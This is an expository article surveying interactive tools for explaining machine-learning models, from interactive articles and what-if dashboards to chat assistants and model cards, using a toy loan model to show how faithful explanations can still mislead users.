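# Interactive explanation tools for machine-learning models: their forms, and whether users judge the model correctly

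## What these tools are, and what it means to judge a model correctly

An explanation interface is software that shows people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs, or how the model behaves more generally. Some of these tools are web articles with a working model inside them. Others are dashboards where a user changes an input and sees how the output changes, workbenches for data analysts, or chat assistants that answer questions about a model. They are interactive because they give information about the model in response to what the user does, for example dragging a slider, picking a case or typing a question. Designers build these tools to help users understand the model, but researchers have to test whether users do understand it.

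A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A bank's model might take facts about a loan applicant and return an approval or a refusal. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large set of past cases, so no one writes the rule by hand. A person can read the numbers in a small model, but a large one can have billions, and reading them gives a person almost no idea of what the model will do next.

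Even when a model is usually right, its output alone is often not enough to act on. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that a fraud check on a transaction should give more than a "yes" or "no", because the people who must act on it want to know which factors led to the flag and how certain the prediction is. They add that the people who build a model and the people who act on it tend to have very different skills. Engineers read performance metrics easily but lack the background that guides the decision, while clinicians and energy traders have that background but know little about the statistics.

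### Where "bespoke and interactive" comes from

The usual document for a model is a model card, a short text with fixed headings that reports the model's purpose, data, performance and limits. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to add interaction to such cards, mentions "explainables" as a complement to them and describes these as "generally bespoke and interactive". Bespoke here means built for one model, dataset and audience rather than from a common template. The description is a single sentence in the introduction, and it cites *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), a survey of interactive articles in general that draws on education, journalism and visualization research. The survey credits interactive articles with five strengths: they can bring readers closer to the data, let them play with a system,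 get them to reflect on what they think, adapt the text to each reader and reduce the mental effort of reading. Judging a model correctly isn't among the five, though some of them might help with it.

The word "explainable" is older than either paper. VISxAI (2018), a workshop on visualization for AI explainability at the IEEE VIS conference, called for "explainables" that would use visualizations to explain how AI techniques work. IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025) lists an eighth edition in November 2025. The call in VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) requires an explainable to have a visual and interactive narrative and to stand on its own. Authors may attach a conventional paper, but reviewers are free to ignore it.

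Many of the workshop's showcase pieces teach a technique, such as k-means clustering or Gaussian processes. Others explain one trained system, like the article by Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf about a system that plays the video game *Doom*. After reading the first kind, someone may understand clustering well and still have no idea what a particular bank's model will do with her application.

### A loan model and three kinds of explanation

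A made-up loan model with two inputs is enough to show how the common kinds of explanation work. It computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

with income in units of 10,000, and approves the application if the score is 4 or more. These are the cases that matter below:

| Case | Income | Missed payments | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 5 | 1 | 7 | approve |
| Applicant A | 4 | 2 | 2 | refuse |
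| Applicant A with one missed payment fewer | 4 | 1 | 5 | approve |
| Applicant B | 2 | 2 | −2 | refuse |
| Applicant B with one missed payment fewer | 2 | 1 | 1 | refuse |

A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. The shares only make sense relative to a comparison case, and the average applicant is a natural choice. Applicant A scores 2 and the average applicant scores 7, a gap of −5. Her income is one unit lower, which contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, and she has one more missed payment, which contributes −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. The two shares add up to the whole gap.

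Now compare her with a blank applicant who has no income and no missed payments, and so scores 0. Her income contributes +8 and her missed payments −6. Nothing about the model or about Applicant A has changed, and yet her income has gone from counting against her to counting for her. Both attributions are correct. A user who sees only a pair of bars, with no mention of the comparison case, has no way to tell which one is on the screen. (For a weighted sum like this one the arithmetic of the shares is at least simple. In models where the effect of one input depends on another, an attribution method also has to choose how to split the joint effect, and different methods choose differently.)

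A *counterfactual explanation* is a change to the input that would have changed the output. If Applicant A had missed one fewer payment, she would have scored 5 and got her loan. There is usually more than one such change. An income of 5 would also have got her the loan, since 10 − 6 = 4 just reaches the line. The designer chooses which of the two the interface displays, and the choice matters because she may be able to raise her income but can't go back and make last year's payment.

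An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases and what the model did with them. Applicant A might see that the model approved someone with an income of 5 and two missed payments, approved someone with an income of 4 and one missed payment, and refused someone with an income of 3 and one missed payment. These examples are accurate, but she has to work out the rule herself. She might well wrongly conclude that an income of 5 is enough, when that income with three missed payments scores only 1, which is too low for approval.

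The counterfactual can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose a loan officer reads that Applicant A would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, and concludes that the same is true of every refused applicant. Applicant B has two missed payments and a score of −2. Removing one raises his score to 1, which is still a refusal, and removing both raises it to 4, just enough for approval. Removing a missed payment always adds 3 points, so it changes the decision only for applicants who score at least 1 and less than 4. The officer has formed a false belief about the model from an explanation that was true of Applicant A.

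### Three judgements, and a fourth thing that is not one

The officer could be right about any of three quantities. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people with quantitative measures, and found that every behavioural measure in them came down to one of these quantities. For any input X, the three are the true answer f(X), the model's output g(X), and the model's error z(X), which is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. For the bank, f is whether lending to this applicant would be a good decision, g is what the model outputs, and z is whether the model got it wrong.

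*Predicting the model* means knowing g. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, Wang and Yin showed participants profiles of criminal defendants with machine explanations and asked them to guess the model's prediction. Researchers call success at this task simulatability. They also measure it less directly by changing an input and asking what the output will be, asking the participant to find a change that flips the output, or asking which input has the most influence. Anyone who had the loan formula could work out the correct answers to all of these questions.

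*Finding faults* means knowing in which kinds of cases z is 1, or knowing that the model relies on something it shouldn't. If the bank's records show that applicants who score 2 or 3 repay just as reliably as those who score 4, then the cut-off is too high and the refusal of Applicant A is a mistake. The person with the formula and the pencil will predict that refusal perfectly without knowing that it is a mistake.

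*Knowing when to rely on the model* is about the case in hand: accept this output, or overrule it? People go wrong in both directions here. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and the opposite error is throwing out a correct one. Experimenters count how often participants follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, or they score the final decision that the person makes with the model's help. Wang and Yin asked this question too, with the same sort of defendant profiles. This time participants saw the model's prediction and had to say whether the defendant would in fact reoffend within two years. (If there are only two possible answers and the person can see which one the model gave, then knowing that the model is wrong and knowing the true answer amount to the same thing.)

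Chen and colleagues group fault-finding and reliance under model error, but it seems better to separate them. A developer can know that a model has a fault without knowing whether a particular file is affected. A model with a known fault may also still be right more often than the officer who is thinking of overruling it.

Success at one of these judgements does not carry over to the others, and Chen and colleagues argue why this is so for prediction. Most explanation methods derive the explanation from the model, so the explanation carries information about the model but none about the true answer beyond what the model already has. To recognise that the model decided wrongly, a person has to bring in something from outside, which Chen and colleagues call task-specific intuition. Their examples include a doctor's knowledge of where the prostate is and the idea that older people tend not to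 reoffend. They prove that, without assumptions about such intuitions, explanations may improve people's understanding of the model's outputs but cannot improve their understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors.

The proof relies on the assumptions of a formal framework, including that the model's output is the best prediction the model can provide. The experiments with people give weaker support, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not directly substantiate the theorems. Participants were more likely to agree with the model's output when the experimenters had prevented them from using their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. But an intuition may be wrong, and an explanation that matches it can then lead people to agree with the model without good reason.

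Different people need to judge different things about a model. According to Chen and colleagues, a loan officer mainly wants the true answer. A loan applicant may care more about what the model does, and especially where it errs, because she might want to appeal. Developers look for errors so they can change the model, while auditors check whether its outputs and errors comply with the law. A tool could help the applicant but be of little use to the officer, so a study that tests only one judgement can't show whether the tool works in general.

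Judging a model correctly is different from liking the explanation tool. Chen and colleagues leave subjective measures, such as how useful people find an explanation, out of their framework. Many studies do collect them, so two terms are needed. *Measured understanding* is understanding scored against the model's real behaviour. *Perceived understanding* is how well users say they understand the model. The loan officer who misread the counterfactual would probably have given it the highest rating for clarity, with good reason, because it was short, concrete and true, but she would still have told Applicant B the wrong thing.

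### Faithfulness, and why it is not enough

The explanations of the loan model so far have been accurate, but many real explanations are not. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on models that process language, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that writes a reason for each decision, after training on reasons that people wrote. If the loan model had such a component, the component could easily produce "refused because of a short employment history", since human lenders give that kind of reason, even though the model has no input for employment history. An applicant who believed this might stay in a job for two years and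 apply again, but the longer employment history would not affect the model's decision. The paper warns that where an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Chat assistants make this a practical problem, because a language model will produce a fluent reason for nearly anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current language models' explanations of their own answers favour plausibility over faithfulness. It conjectures that training on human feedback may be partly to blame, but does not measure this effect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination (language models making things up) often uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the output sticks to what the user supplied.

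One line of arithmetic is enough to check whether an explanation of the loan model is faithful. No such direct check exists for a large model, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem and points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so the verdict can change with the task and the model. A claim that a tool's explanations "are faithful" therefore means, at best, that they passed a particular proxy test.

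Even if explanations pass all of these tests, their faithfulness to the model doesn't establish that a user will judge the model correctly. In the earlier attribution for Applicant A, income contributes −2 and missed payments −3. For Applicant B, compared with the same average applicant, income contributes −6 and missed payments −3. Both attributions are faithful, but a user could naturally conclude from the first that missed payments matter more than income, and would then be wrong about Applicant B.

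Paterakis and colleagues describe the same problem when engineers hand a model over to decision-makers. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The decision-makers read the list with causal questions in mind. They want to know how the prediction would change under an intervention they could actually make, and whether they can trust the data in all operating conditions. They can't learn either from a ranking. The account is based on practical experience and a reading of the literature, not a controlled test, but the loan model supports it. A score that rises with income shows only that the model treats richer applicants as safer, not that lending to them is safer.

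What a person learns from an explanation also depends on its purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations between people, including learning a better internal model for future decisions, checking whether the explainer is right, justifying, and persuading. A persuasive interface can make users feel that they understand a model better without improving their predictions of its behavior.

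An unfaithful explanation can also lead a user to correct predictions, which makes it harder to test whether she understands the model. Suppose a user is told that the loan model refuses everyone with two or more missed payments. The model has no such rule, but the explanation gives her the right answer for Applicant A, Applicant B and the average applicant. An experimenter who tested only those three would wrongly conclude that she understood the model. Exposing her mistake would require a case such as an applicant with an income of 5 and two missed payments, whom the model approves.

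## How explanation interfaces are built

Most explanation interfaces repeat the same short cycle. The user picks a case or changes an input, the software passes it to the model or to a simpler stand-in, an explanation method runs, and the screen updates. In *explAIner*, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) describe this cycle for their own tool, which plugs into TensorBoard, a program developers use to inspect neural networks. The user chooses an explanation method and a data sample. The browser sends the sample to a server, which loads the trained model from a saved file, runs the method, and returns the prediction and the explanation. The browser then shows both on a card.

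### Where errors enter the cycle

A mistake at any one step can leave the user with a false belief, even if every other step works perfectly.

The user's choice of case can mislead her. The loan officer who looked only at Applicant A got a true answer but drew a false conclusion because she never tried Applicant B. The software also limits which cases she can choose. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) report in *The What-If Tool* that their dashboard can hold about 100,000 rows of ordinary tabular data on a laptop but only about 2,000 small images. With a larger dataset, the user explores a sample, which may leave out the few unusual cases that a fault affects. If she edits a case by hand, she can create an unrealistic applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and the model will still return an output.

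The interface then queries a model, which may be a saved copy of the one that makes the decisions or a stand-in for it. A saved copy can be older than the model in use, and a stand-in is a different model that will sometimes give a different answer. In *RuleMatrix*, Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) built lists of if-then rules to imitate neural networks and other classifiers. On average, the rules agreed with the original model in 86.8% to 97.9% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model. At the low end, they misstated the model's output in about one case in eight.

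The explanation also depends on the method used to compute it. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for feature attribution. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near the case being explained and, in its simplest form, reports the weights. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for that case and a typical output, and divides it among the features. For the loan model, LIME would recover weights of about 2 for income and −3 for missed payments, so missed payments would rank first for every applicant. SHAP, with the average applicant as the typical case, would give Applicant B the attribution worked out earlier, in which income ranks first. Neither result is wrong, but they measure different things, and a bar chart would look much the same for both.

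Finally, the display can mislead. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that draws one line chart per input. If each chart has its own vertical scale, an input that barely affects the model's predictions fills its chart as fully as one that dominates them. A switch puts all the charts on a common scale, but users have to remember whether it is on. In a study of the tool with 12 data scientists, some at first mistook a chart about a single case for a description of the whole model.

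Products that look very different use the same cycle. Interactive articles are usually custom-built. The dashboards, workbenches and chat assistants below are mostly general programs into which someone loads a particular model and dataset. These programs are easier to reuse, but their designers can't tailor the text and layout to what a particular audience is likely to misunderstand.

### Interactive articles

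An interactive article is a web page that places a working model or simulation within the text, so that readers can test a claim where they read it. It is the form best suited to a general audience because readers need only a browser. Hohman and colleagues drew on more than sixty examples in their survey of interactive articles and catalogued the techniques used. With *details on demand*, the page gives an overview first and reveals a definition or a number when the reader hovers over the relevant part. Other techniques are sliders on a live simulation, several linked pictures of the same idea, quizzes on earlier material and text that adapts to personal details the reader enters.

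Asking readers to guess first is a particularly useful way to explain a model. The *New York Times* does this in its "You Draw It" pieces, where readers draw the line they expect before the page reveals the data. An article about the loan model could show that Applicant A would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, then ask what happens to Applicant B after the same change. Readers who have overgeneralised will guess "approve" and then see the model return "refuse". Researchers use the same task to measure simulatability, so the page could record the guesses to give its author a rough idea of whether the explanation works.

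An article that explains a particular model can misrepresent it, a risk that doesn't arise when the article teaches a general idea through a simulation. One of the survey's examples simulates Boids, a set of simple rules that makes dots flock like birds, and the simulation on the page is itself what the reader is meant to learn about. The piece on the *Doom*-playing system, however, explains a particular trained system and could get it wrong. If a model is too large to run in a browser, the author has to substitute a smaller one or a set of stored answers, and the reader then learns about those. The text can also become outdated. If the bank retrains its model and plugs the new version into the page, the sliders will be right, but a sentence above them that says missed payments count for more than income may have become false, and the software doesn't check it.

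The survey is enthusiastic about the form but open about its drawbacks. Someone usually has to design and program each main diagram individually, often from scratch, and the work is closer to building a website than to writing a blog post. Few people have all the editorial, design and programming skills required, so a team often does it. Researchers have little reason to take part, since their careers depend on papers. Web technology also changes fast enough to break an article within a few years. For this reason, *The Parametric Press*, an online magazine run by two of the survey's writers, offers a downloadable archive of each article. Making such pages accessible to people with disabilities is an open problem, and it is harder than for plain writing because the pages mix text, video and moving graphics.

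Readers may not use the controls at all. The *New York Times* has reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with non-static content, and suggested that designers move away from interactivity. Hohman and colleagues describe this as one of the few figures available, because large publishers don't share their data, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well interactive articles work. News readers may also behave differently from an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her. Still, readers shouldn't have to move a slider to learn an article's main lesson. The text should also give the answer to the guess about Applicant B, for people who scroll past the controls.

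### What-if dashboards

A dashboard replaces most of the text with interactive controls. Google's What-If Tool, for example, needs only a trained model and a sample of data. It treats the model as a black box, meaning that it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any kind of model. Users can load two models and compare them.

Suppose the loan officer wants to know whether Applicant A would have got her loan with one fewer missed payment. The officer finds the applicant among the dots on the screen, changes the missed payments from 2 to 1 and runs the model again. The score rises from 2 to 5, and the decision changes from "refuse" to "approve". Wexler and colleagues also use a bank loan as an example, and they consider such hypotheticals one of the most powerful ways to analyse a model.

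She can also ask what would have to be different for Applicant A to be approved. The What-If Tool then finds the most similar person in the loaded data whom the model approved and displays the differences. It doesn't search for the smallest change that would get A approved, so its "counterfactual" is partly an example-based explanation. To measure similarity in a numeric input, the tool divides the difference between the two people by that input's standard deviation across the dataset. By default, it adds up the results over all inputs.

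This rule has a consequence that a user could easily miss. Imagine that the loaded data contains two approved applicants who resemble Applicant A, whose income is 4 and who has two missed payments:

| Approved applicant | Distance if the standard deviation is 2 for income and 1 for missed payments | Distance if it is 1 for income and 2 for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income 5, two missed payments | 0.5 | 1 |
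| Income 4, one missed payment | 1 | 0.5 |

With the first dataset, the tool selects the person with the higher income, which suggests that Applicant A should earn more. With the second, it selects the person with fewer missed payments. The model is the same in both cases, and only the spread of the other applicants differs.

The nearest case can mislead users about how a feature affects a prediction. In a real example from the tool's paper, a neural network trained on US census data to predict whether someone has a high income placed a person with a capital gain of $3,411 in the low-income group. The most similar person in the high-income group had a capital gain of zero, so a user might conclude that smaller gains raise the score for high income. But raising the original person's capital gain to $20,000 increased that score from 0.336 to 0.991. The network associates small gains with low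 incomes and large gains with high ones, while a gain of zero, which about 90% of people in the data have, isn't clearly associated with either.

A *partial dependence plot* can reveal such a pattern. It varies one input across its range, holds the rest of the case fixed and draws the model's output as a line. The What-If Tool computes ten evenly spaced points by default. Capital gains in the census data run up to about $100,000, so the default points would be about $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,411 could fall between two of them. A user who suspects such a dip can set a narrower range.

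The tool also draws an averaged version of the plot for the whole dataset, which can hide differences between applicants. Suppose a different loan model takes off 6 points per missed payment for people with low incomes and nothing for people with high incomes. If there are equal numbers of both, the averaged line falls by 3 points per missed payment, which is wrong for every applicant. Comparing it with the lines for a few individual applicants would reveal the mismatch.

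Hypotheticals show the officer what the model does, but to find out where it is wrong she needs the true answers. If the dataset includes them, the What-If Tool can break down accuracy and error rates by group, and let her move the cut-off and watch the errors change. She can also specify how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, and the tool will find the best cut-off for the loaded data. This could expose the loan model's fault of refusing people with scores of 2 or 3 who would have repaid. However, the bank knows how people with those scores repay only if it has lent to some of them, perhaps under an older policy.

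Wexler and colleagues first hoped their tool would reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. After testing it with a variety of users, they narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers, because using it requires a trained model and a dataset. A bank could remove that obstacle by setting up the tool for its loan officers, but they would still have to know which plot to use for their question.

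Gamut takes a different approach to accuracy: it restricts the kind of model instead of approximating it. It works only with *generalized additive models*, which have the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

where β₀ is a constant, x₁ to x_M are the inputs, and each f is a curve that turns one input into points. The output is simply the sum. The loan model is a very plain member of this family. With the average applicant as the baseline, β₀ is 7, income contributes 2 × (income − 5) and missed payments contribute −3 × (missed payments − 1).

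Gamut draws each curve as a line chart, and together the charts show the whole model. Beside them, a "waterfall" chart starts from the constant and adds the contributions for one case in turn, which for Applicant A gives 7 − 2 − 3 = 2. The screen also has a table of the raw data. The three views are linked. Selecting a row in the table marks that case with a dot on every curve, and moving the mouse along a curve shows what the prediction would be at each value.

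Gamut makes it easy to compare cases. In a model of house prices, its designers found two houses with predictions of $190,606 and $188,620. The first house's quality rating added $22,295 to its predicted price, while the second's subtracted $14,340, so other features must have offset most of that gap. Someone who saw only the two predictions might have assumed that the model had treated the houses alike.

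Before building Gamut, its designers interviewed nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners and listed six things that an interface of this kind should let people do: explain one case, compare several, ask what-if questions, find similar cases, find regions where the model is uncertain, and rank the inputs by importance. Gamut supports all six for its own family of models, but it can't be used on an arbitrary neural network. Hohman and colleagues noticed that the data scientists in the Gamut study were keen to rationalise explanations without first asking whether they were correct. This did little harm because Gamut's explanations match the model exactly, but the same people would presumably do it with tools whose explanations are only approximate.

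### Analysts' workbenches

A dashboard lets a user query a finished model, while a workbench supports a longer job in which an analyst inspects a model, diagnoses a problem and perhaps changes the model. The distinction isn't sharp, and Gamut could be called either.

explAIner divides this job into understanding, diagnosis and refinement, with a fourth screen for reporting. It draws the neural network as a graph and offers a toolbox of explanation methods. Some of them, like LIME, explain the output for one sample. Others work on a single part of the network and show, for instance, how its numbers changed during training. Along the edge of the screen runs a "provenance bar", where the analyst can save findings and add notes, so that she or a colleague can later see what led to a decision. This is a useful feature that simpler tools tend to lack. An analyst who tries twenty explanations and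 remembers the one that made sense could easily fool herself, and a record of the other nineteen makes this harder, provided she saves them. (explAIner leaves the choice of what to save to the user.)

In one example, a network misreads a handwritten seven, and two methods that highlight influential pixels suggest that it relies on the wrong parts of the image. explAIner recommends adding convolutional layers, which suit images. After the change, the network classifies the image correctly, and the highlights fall on what Spinner and colleagues call the relevant features. But a person judges the highlights by comparing them with her own idea of what makes a seven. This tests whether the highlights are plausible, not whether they are faithful to how the network classifies the image.

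explAIner is meant for developers, people who apply ready-made models in their work, and novices who want to learn. It doesn't cater separately for consumers of AI products. A trial with nine participants suggests that this range is too wide for one interface, since about half of them thought the tool too complex for beginners. Participants also complained that they didn't trust the output of the explanation methods. The tool already puts a second card beneath each result to describe how the method works and how to read the result. Its designers suggest adding visual explanations of the explanations, though these might need explaining too.

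RuleMatrix is for a different user, the doctor or financial analyst who has to work with a model but knows little about machine learning. It replaces the model on the screen with a list of rules. To build the list, the software estimates how the training data is distributed, generates new artificial cases from that distribution, asks the model to label them, and trains a rule list on those labels. The fit to the model is the *fidelity*:

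fidelity = (number of cases where the rules and the model agree) / (number of cases)

The main view is a grid with a row for each rule and a column for each input, so that the user can run her eye down a column and see every rule that mentions, say, income. The order of the rows matters. A list for the loan model might begin:

1. If missed payments are 2 or more and income is below 5, refuse.
2. If income is 3.5 or more, approve.

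Rule 2 applies only to applicants whom rule 1 did not match. Read by itself, it would grant a loan to Applicant A, who has an income of 4, but she already matches rule 1. RuleMatrix shows this order as a stream of data that runs down beside the grid, from which a branch splits off at each rule.

RuleMatrix also shows two easily confused kinds of error separately. For each rule, one mark shows how often the rule agrees with the model, and a set of bars shows how often the model agrees with the truth. In the terms of the previous section, the user can judge from the mark whether to trust the rule as an account of g, and can learn about z from the bars. Few of the explanations discussed so far include any statement of how far they can be trusted.

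Even so, the threshold for a green mark is lenient, since fidelity only has to be above 80%. Suppose 100 applicants have two or more missed payments, and the loan model refuses 85 of them but approves the other 15 because their incomes are high enough. The rule "two or more missed payments: refuse" would get a green mark of 85, and a user who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to refuse the other 15.

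Longer rule lists match the model more closely, but people find them harder to understand. For the loan model, the income needed for approval is 2 with no missed payments, 3.5 with one, 5 with two and 6.5 with three, so an exact list needs a separate threshold for each number of missed payments. Ming and colleagues warn that a complex model may need hundreds of rules. Users can hide rules that cover few cases or have low confidence, which reduces clutter but also hides how the model treats unusual people. The designers had checked readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 inputs. They acknowledge that they had not fully validated the method with experts in any field, who are its intended users. Most of the nine people in their trial were computer science graduate students.

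### Chat assistants

Users of all these tools must know where to look. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) argue that the What-If Tool demands expertise because users must know which explanation to run. Their system, TalkToModel, lets people type a question. It works with any classifier for tabular data, and they hoped it would reach people with little technical skill.

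The loan officer types her earlier question, asking what would happen if Applicant A had one fewer missed payment. A language model translates it into a small formal language, roughly as "filter the data to Applicant A; decrease missed payments by 1; predict". The system runs these operations on the real model and uses a prewritten sentence to report that the model now predicts approval. She doesn't have to find a dot on a screen or know the word "counterfactual". If she then asks "What about Applicant B?", the system can reuse the previous operation with a new filter and report that the model still predicts refusal.

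The formal language includes operations to compute feature importance, generate counterfactuals, find patterns in the model's errors, report accuracy and define terms. Slack and colleagues compared it with a published list of 31 questions that people ask about AI systems and found that it could express 30 of them.

This design is most vulnerable at the translation step. For each new dataset, the system fills templates with the names and values of the inputs to generate 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with their translations, and trains the language model on them. The designers tested it on questions that crowd workers had reworded. The best version produced exactly the right translation for 63.5% of questions about a German credit dataset, 66.4% for one on criminal reoffending and 76.8% for one on diabetes. On questions that combined operations in ways absent from its training examples,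 it did much worse, with 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. Exact match is a strict standard, however. In a trial, health-care workers and machine-learning professionals answered questions about a model more accurately with TalkToModel than with a dashboard, and the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. But those 6 may not include messages that it resolved into the wrong operation.

A safeguard in the design makes such mistakes harder to notice. While the language model writes its translation, the software blocks every symbol that would break the rules of the formal language, so the translation always runs, even if it misrepresents the question. Suppose the officer asks what would happen if Applicant A's income went up by 1, and the system instead sets the income to 1. The correct answer is approval, but the system calculates a score of 2 − 6 = −4 and reports a refusal in a fluent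 sentence. TalkToModel's replies restate the group and the change that the system applied, so a careful reader has a chance to notice the error. In a dashboard, the officer would have entered the new income of 5 herself, with no translation involved.

TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method for the user, unless she asks for a specific one. It runs LIME with several settings as well as a version of SHAP, and keeps whichever scores highest on a test of faithfulness. The test takes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important, adds small random changes to them and measures how far the model's output moves on average:

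Fudge = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + noise on the chosen inputs)|

Here f is the model's output, x is the case, and N is the number of random changes, 10,000 in practice. The system repeats this for the top input, the top two and so on, up to half the inputs, and adds the results. If an explanation has found the inputs that matter, disturbing them should have a large effect.

For Applicant B's loan score, the test would use only the top-ranked input, because there are just two inputs. Noise on missed payments moves the score by three times the size of the noise, and noise on income moves it by twice the size. The system would therefore choose the explanation that ranks missed payments first and discard the SHAP-style attribution, which ranks income first. But that attribution correctly explained why Applicant B scores so far below the average applicant, which is what the officer was asking. The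 test measures sensitivity to small changes and doesn't take the officer's question into account. It also adds noise of the same size to every numeric input, so the result can depend on whether income is in thousands or tens of thousands, unless someone rescales the data first.

Language models have improved a great deal since TalkToModel, and *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for more of the process. It replaces the specially trained translator and prewritten sentences with a single off-the-shelf language model that can call functions. The model reads the question and the conversation so far, picks one of 11 functions (for example, "why not this other answer?"), asks for any missing information, and writes the reply itself. Developers don't have to generate training examples for each dataset. The model chose the right function for 86% to 96% of questions, depending on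 the test. These figures don't measure whether it also filled in the right details, so they can't be compared with TalkToModel's. In a study with 30 participants, people completed tasks more accurately with the new conversational layer than with TalkToModel's original one.

When the language model words its replies freely, it can misstate the explanation, a risk that the prewritten sentences had largely removed. On 71 question-and-answer pairs from two subject areas, the reply fully matched what the function had returned in 93.6% and 91.5% of cases. In the rest, the user would have read something unsupported, even if the model and the explanation method were both right. Nguyen and colleagues note that this measures only whether the reply preserves the explanation, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The language model can also answer from its own general knowledge without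 calling a function. If the officer asks why people with missed payments are a risk, she may get a sensible paragraph about lending that has nothing to do with her bank's model, presented in the same window and tone as answers that are based on it.

### Browsers for the inside of a language model

The tools described so far explain models that have a modest number of named inputs. A large language model has no "income" column to edit, and its internal numbers have no labels. Some recent tools therefore try to find meaningful units inside the model and let people browse them. Neuronpedia, an open website of this kind, centres on *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. A user can open a feature and see a short description and the passages of text that activate it most strongly. *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents an interactive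 tool for exploring individual neurons and concepts chosen in advance, and names Neuronpedia as the only other application its authors know of that supports interactive exploration of such representations.

A related kind of browser displays *attribution graphs*, which researchers introduced in 2025. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the features that were active, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to others and to the next word. The user types or selects a prompt, and the software runs the model together with a stand-in made of features, estimates the influences, and displays the graph. The stand-in is again imperfect, and the graph for one prompt may not hold for the next, just as Applicant A's counterfactual didn't hold for Applicant B.

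Labels are a further source of error. The nodes in a raw graph are only numbered, and there are far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers including Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, have tried to automate the work. In *ADAG* (2026), a language model receives passages with the words that activate a unit marked, and describes what they have in common. A second prompt asks for a description, in as few words as possible, of what the unit contributes to the text that follows. Short labels keep a graph readable, but they leave out exceptions. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in most financial passages and also in a few about rivers may be labeled "finance". A user who sees it active on a sentence about fishing would then wrongly conclude that the model is treating the sentence as financial.

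Researchers can test the labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes two such tests. In the first, a language model is given the evidence about one feature and must pick the matching label out of ten, so guessing would succeed one time in ten. In the second, it is given a label and ten passages and must pick the five that belong to that feature, and guessing would get all five right only one time in 252. A good result shows that a label carries real information, but how much it shows depends on the wrong options. For example, a model will easily pick "finance" over nine labels about sport and cookery, even if the feature responds only to mortgages.

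The second of these tests resembles simulatability, since the task is to work out from an explanation what the feature responds to. However, a language model does this task, and a person may read the same label differently. I found no test in which people used Neuronpedia or an attribution-graph browser and then predicted the behaviour of the model being explained, though one may well exist.

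## How they differ from model cards and other standard documents

A written document is a much simpler way to tell people about a model than any of these tools, and the best-known kind is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page card with it. They were worried about faults discovered only after a model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems had higher error rates for groups such as darker-skinned women.

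### What goes on a model card

The proposal has nine headings. The right-hand column gives what the bank might write under each for the loan model:

| Heading | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Weighted sum of income and missed payments; version, date, developer and contact address |
| Intended use | Helping loan officers with personal loans; not for mortgages |
| Factors | Age and sex of applicants |
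| Metrics | Share of good borrowers refused and of bad borrowers approved, at a cut-off of 4 |
| Evaluation data | Past loans that the bank set aside for testing |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Both error rates for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Harm to people wrongly refused, and what the bank did to reduce it |
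| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test data; further tests needed |

Mitchell and colleagues put a lot of weight on the quantitative analyses, and in particular on combinations of groups. Suppose the bank tests the loan model on 400 people who would have repaid, and counts how many of them it refuses:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
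| Men | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model refuses women and men at the same rate, and younger and older people at the same rate. But it refuses younger women and older men three times as often as older women and younger men. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, although the women were white and the Black people were men.

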